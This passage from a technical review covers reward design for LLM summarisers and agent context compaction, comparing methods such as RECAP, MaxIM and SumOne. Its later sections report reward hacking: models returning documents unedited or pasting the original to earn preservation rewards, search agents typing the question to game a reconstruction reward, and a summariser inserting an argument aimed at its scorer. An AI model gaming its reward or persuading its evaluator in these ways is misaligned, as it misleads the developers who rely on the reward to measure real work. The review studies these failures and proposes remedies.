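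However, the reward counts content by volume, so an eight-word instruction in a block full of search results adds little to recall, even if it forbids the agent from deleting anything. Zhang and colleagues keep the original task and the system instructions outside the summary, which protects rules given there but not rules the user adds later.

### Credit for a single summary

Developers can also train an agent to do a task and summarize its history together by rewarding success at the final task, but this gives weak feedback about any one summary. An agent that summarizes its history three times and then fails gets zero reward for everything it wrote, including two summaries that may have been fine.

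Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, gave each summary its own reward, based on how much it changed what the agent did next. After a compaction, the agent continues from a shortened context $\tilde h$. A program feeds the same continuation to the same model along with $h$, the context from just before the compaction, and compares the probabilities at every token the agent writes:

$$D(m) = \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde h, s_j)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big)$$

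Here $m$ is the summary, $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and $s_j$ is everything between the compaction and token $j$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The sum stops at the next compaction, and the summary's reward is $-D(m)$.

This reward weighs a detail by how much it affects what the agent does, not by its length. Suppose the agent is about to type a digit of an account number. With the old context, the model gives the right digit a probability of 99%. If the summary lost the number and the model now gives all ten digits equal probability, that one digit adds about 3.8 to the distortion. Dropping a web page that the agent never needed again adds almost nothing. But the reward doesn't register the loss of a number that the agent needs only after the next compaction. Nor does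 it penalize a summary for dropping a rule that the agent would have broken even with the rule in its context.

Jiang and colleagues also train the actions that follow a summary. Training makes a token more likely if the model with the old context gives it a higher probability than the model with the summary does, and less likely otherwise. They tested both parts on a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training signal | Web research, correct | Software repair, correct | Average summary length in web research (tokens) |
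|---|---|---|---|
| Final task success only | 58.2% | 46.8% | 1,146 |
| With the summary reward | 56.7% | 47.9% | 1,788 |
| With training of later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% | 468 |
| With both | 62.8% | 51.1% | 709 |

The full method gained 4.6 and 4.3 percentage points, but the summary reward alone gained almost nothing. Much of the improvement must therefore depend on how the agent learned to act with a summary, and the scores don't show that the summaries kept more information. If a summary has lost an account number, training the later actions can at best teach the agent to look it up again, and at worst to guess. The web-research gain is also uncertain, since the full method's score had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over four evaluation runs.

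Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, trained a summariser that reads a long text in passages and rewrites its notes after each one. Final success gives weak credit here too, because in training one score arrives after up to 20 rewrites. They therefore added two rewards for every rewrite, both calculated by a separate model $q$ that they had trained beforehand:

$$r_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\log\frac{q(Y \mid z)}{q(Y \mid \text{no notes})}, \qquad r_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{|z|}\log\frac{q(z \mid \tilde H)}{q(z \mid \text{no source})}$$

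Here $z$ is the new version of the notes, and $\tilde H$ is the summariser's source, mainly the previous notes and the new passage. $Y$ is the content the notes will have to support later, such as answers to questions about the text. The summariser never sees $Y$. The first reward is high if the notes make the right answers more probable, and the second is high if the source makes the notes more probable.

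The second reward is included because the first can encourage invention. A summariser that adds a typical result for the kind of paper it is reading may well raise the probability of the right answer. Jeong and colleagues point out that testing whether the source can be reconstructed from the notes wouldn't stop this, because adding a false sentence to true ones doesn't make the source harder to reconstruct. Scoring the notes themselves does detect the invention, because a claim with no basis in the source is no more probable with the source than without it.

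In the main test, the summariser could keep only 500 tokens of notes on a scientific paper. A frozen model then answered multiple-choice questions from the notes alone and lost points for wrong guesses. Training on the final score alone gave a score of 54.4%, and adding the two rewards raised it to 66.4%. On questions about details from early in the paper, the score rose from 32.2% to 48.6%.

This gain depended on both the second reward and the weighting schedule. Without the second reward, the score was 51.5%, lower than when the model was trained on the final score alone. Jeong and colleagues reduced the weight of both rewards to zero about halfway through training, so that the model finished by learning the task itself. When they kept the weight constant, the score was only 57.1%.

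The gains from the three methods aren't comparable, because SumOne's is measured against an untrained summariser and the other two against models trained on final task success alone. SumOne needs only recorded histories, while MaxIM needs training texts with known answers, and RECAP needs access to the agent's probabilities, which rules out most commercial models.

### Unedited documents and appended copies

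A model can raise a preservation reward without doing the task, most easily by returning the document unedited, which gives a perfect round trip. Under the two-level reward, an unedited copy of the contract also scores at least 1, which is higher than any genuine attempt at the rewrite that lost a single item.

Kong and colleagues report that, in chemistry, their format check easily prevents a model from returning its input unchanged. A format check can work when the output has to look different from the input, as a description looks different from a molecule's formula. It can't detect that a contract was returned unedited, because the original is already a valid contract.

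The reward needs a score for carrying out the instruction, separate from the score for preserving content. If the model had to split a ledger by category, a program can check whether each payment is in the right file. If it had to rewrite a contract in plain language, a judge can compare each clause with the original and decide whether it became simpler. Multiplying the instruction score by the preservation score is better than averaging them. An unedited copy scores 1 for preservation and 0 for the instruction, which averages 0.50. A clumsy attempt that scores 0.6 and 0.3 averages 0.45, so training would favour the copy. Multiplying gives the copy 0 and the attempt 0.18.

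A model could also carry out the edit and paste the original underneath. The inverse step then only has to delete everything above the copy. Laban and colleagues exclude edits that only add material, but this is not enough in training, where a model can attach a copy to any output if doing so increases its reward.

*Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shortcut in training search agents. An agent was rewarded if a frozen model could work out the original question from the record of the search, so it could earn the reward by typing the question into the search box. To prevent this, the researchers removed the agent's final answer from the record and replaced names in its queries with labels such as "location", but left the search results unchanged. The average score on seven sets of questions was 0.606 with this version and 0.561 when the frozen model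 saw the full record. Removing the queries entirely gave 0.584, so keeping their structure helped.

For a contract, a developer could limit the output's length or delete long verbatim copies before the inverse step. Some clauses have to stay as they are, so the program would need a list of permitted copies. Masking names would be the wrong remedy, because the reward should protect names and numbers.

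### Longer summaries and text written for the scorer

Summaries tend to grow longer during training, since every extra sentence might earn a reward. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise LinkedIn members' profiles and activity. They rewarded it when a larger, frozen model could use the summary to predict whether a member would apply for a job. Without a limit on length, the summaries grew so quickly that the researchers stopped the training early.

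Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth in length, and a penalty stopped it. The penalty subtracted $10^{-5}(n-150)^2$ from the reward for a summary of $n > 150$ tokens, so a 250-token summary lost 0.1 and a 450-token summary lost 0.9. The average length settled at around 150 tokens.

A length penalty can encourage a model to drop details, because that is an easy way to save space. When Zhang and colleagues doubled SumOne's penalty, its score on past conversations fell from 0.47 to 0.38. Combining the penalty with a gate would help. If only outputs that keep every critical item can earn a reward, and the penalty never pushes a complete output's reward below zero, the model can't increase its reward by omitting an account number.

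Arora and colleagues also found summaries that were optimized for the scorer at the expense of everything else. This was worst when the reward was the frozen model's confidence in the right prediction. These summaries focused on a member's recent applications and left out most of the profile. Instead of describing the member, one even included an argument aimed at the scorer, that the member's relevance to certain jobs was extremely high.

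A simpler reward, 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, reduced the problem, probably because further persuasion doesn't increase the reward once the prediction is right. A judge rated the resulting summaries at 89.5% for accuracy and 94% for conciseness, compared with 84.7% and 75% for the confidence reward. This supports using a coarse reward, despite the sparse feedback that makes training with a gate inefficient.

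The summariser sometimes added a list of jobs that the member might like, with little basis in the data. Because the list always came in a new paragraph, the researchers gave a reward of −1 to any summary with more than one paragraph. This worked, but only because the paragraph break identified the unwanted text.

Scoring only the final output can have a similar effect. In a second experiment, Jeong and colleagues trained a model to keep notes on what a user wanted during a conversation. When the only reward was the accuracy of the final notes, those notes scored 8.79 out of 10, close to MaxIM's 9.00. But when an assistant used the notes during live conversations with simulated users, GPT-4.1 rated satisfaction 0.30 points lower than for an assistant without notes, while MaxIM's notes raised the ratings by 0.05. Jeong and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the notes partway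 through the conversation, which misled the assistant but did not lower the reward in training.

The remedy in both cases is to make the test hard to predict. SumOne does this by hiding random blocks, and a developer could also check the notes at random moments or rotate the questions and the scoring models. The developer should also keep some questions and one scoring model out of training, to tell whether the summaries improved or only became better suited to the scorer.

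### Whether exact details survived

None of these papers reports how many exact account numbers, dates or amounts survived with and without its reward. Kong and colleagues come closest, since they count a molecule as recovered only if the whole string matches, after allowing for different ways of writing the same molecule, so one wrong atom is a failure. Attia and Fikri measure overlapping text, which a changed digit barely affects. Jiang and colleagues measure completed tasks. Zhang and colleagues instruct their summariser to preserve exact names, dates and numbers, but the reward depends on another model's estimate of how much content was recovered.

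Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the final notes on each scientific paper into individual claims and compare them with the source. MaxIM's notes contained an average of 54.0 supported claims, compared with 47.3 in notes from a model trained on the final score alone. A larger share of the claims in MaxIM's notes also contradicted the paper (1.06% against 0.65%). MaxIM may therefore have altered more content, but Jeong and colleagues don't report how many of the contradictions were wrong numbers.

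Laban and colleagues' parsers do compare exact quantities, but they are built to evaluate models, not to train them. Researchers could test the reward directly without much difficulty. They could put known account numbers into long histories, including pairs that differ in one digit, train one summariser with the reward and one without it, and search both sets of summaries for the exact strings.
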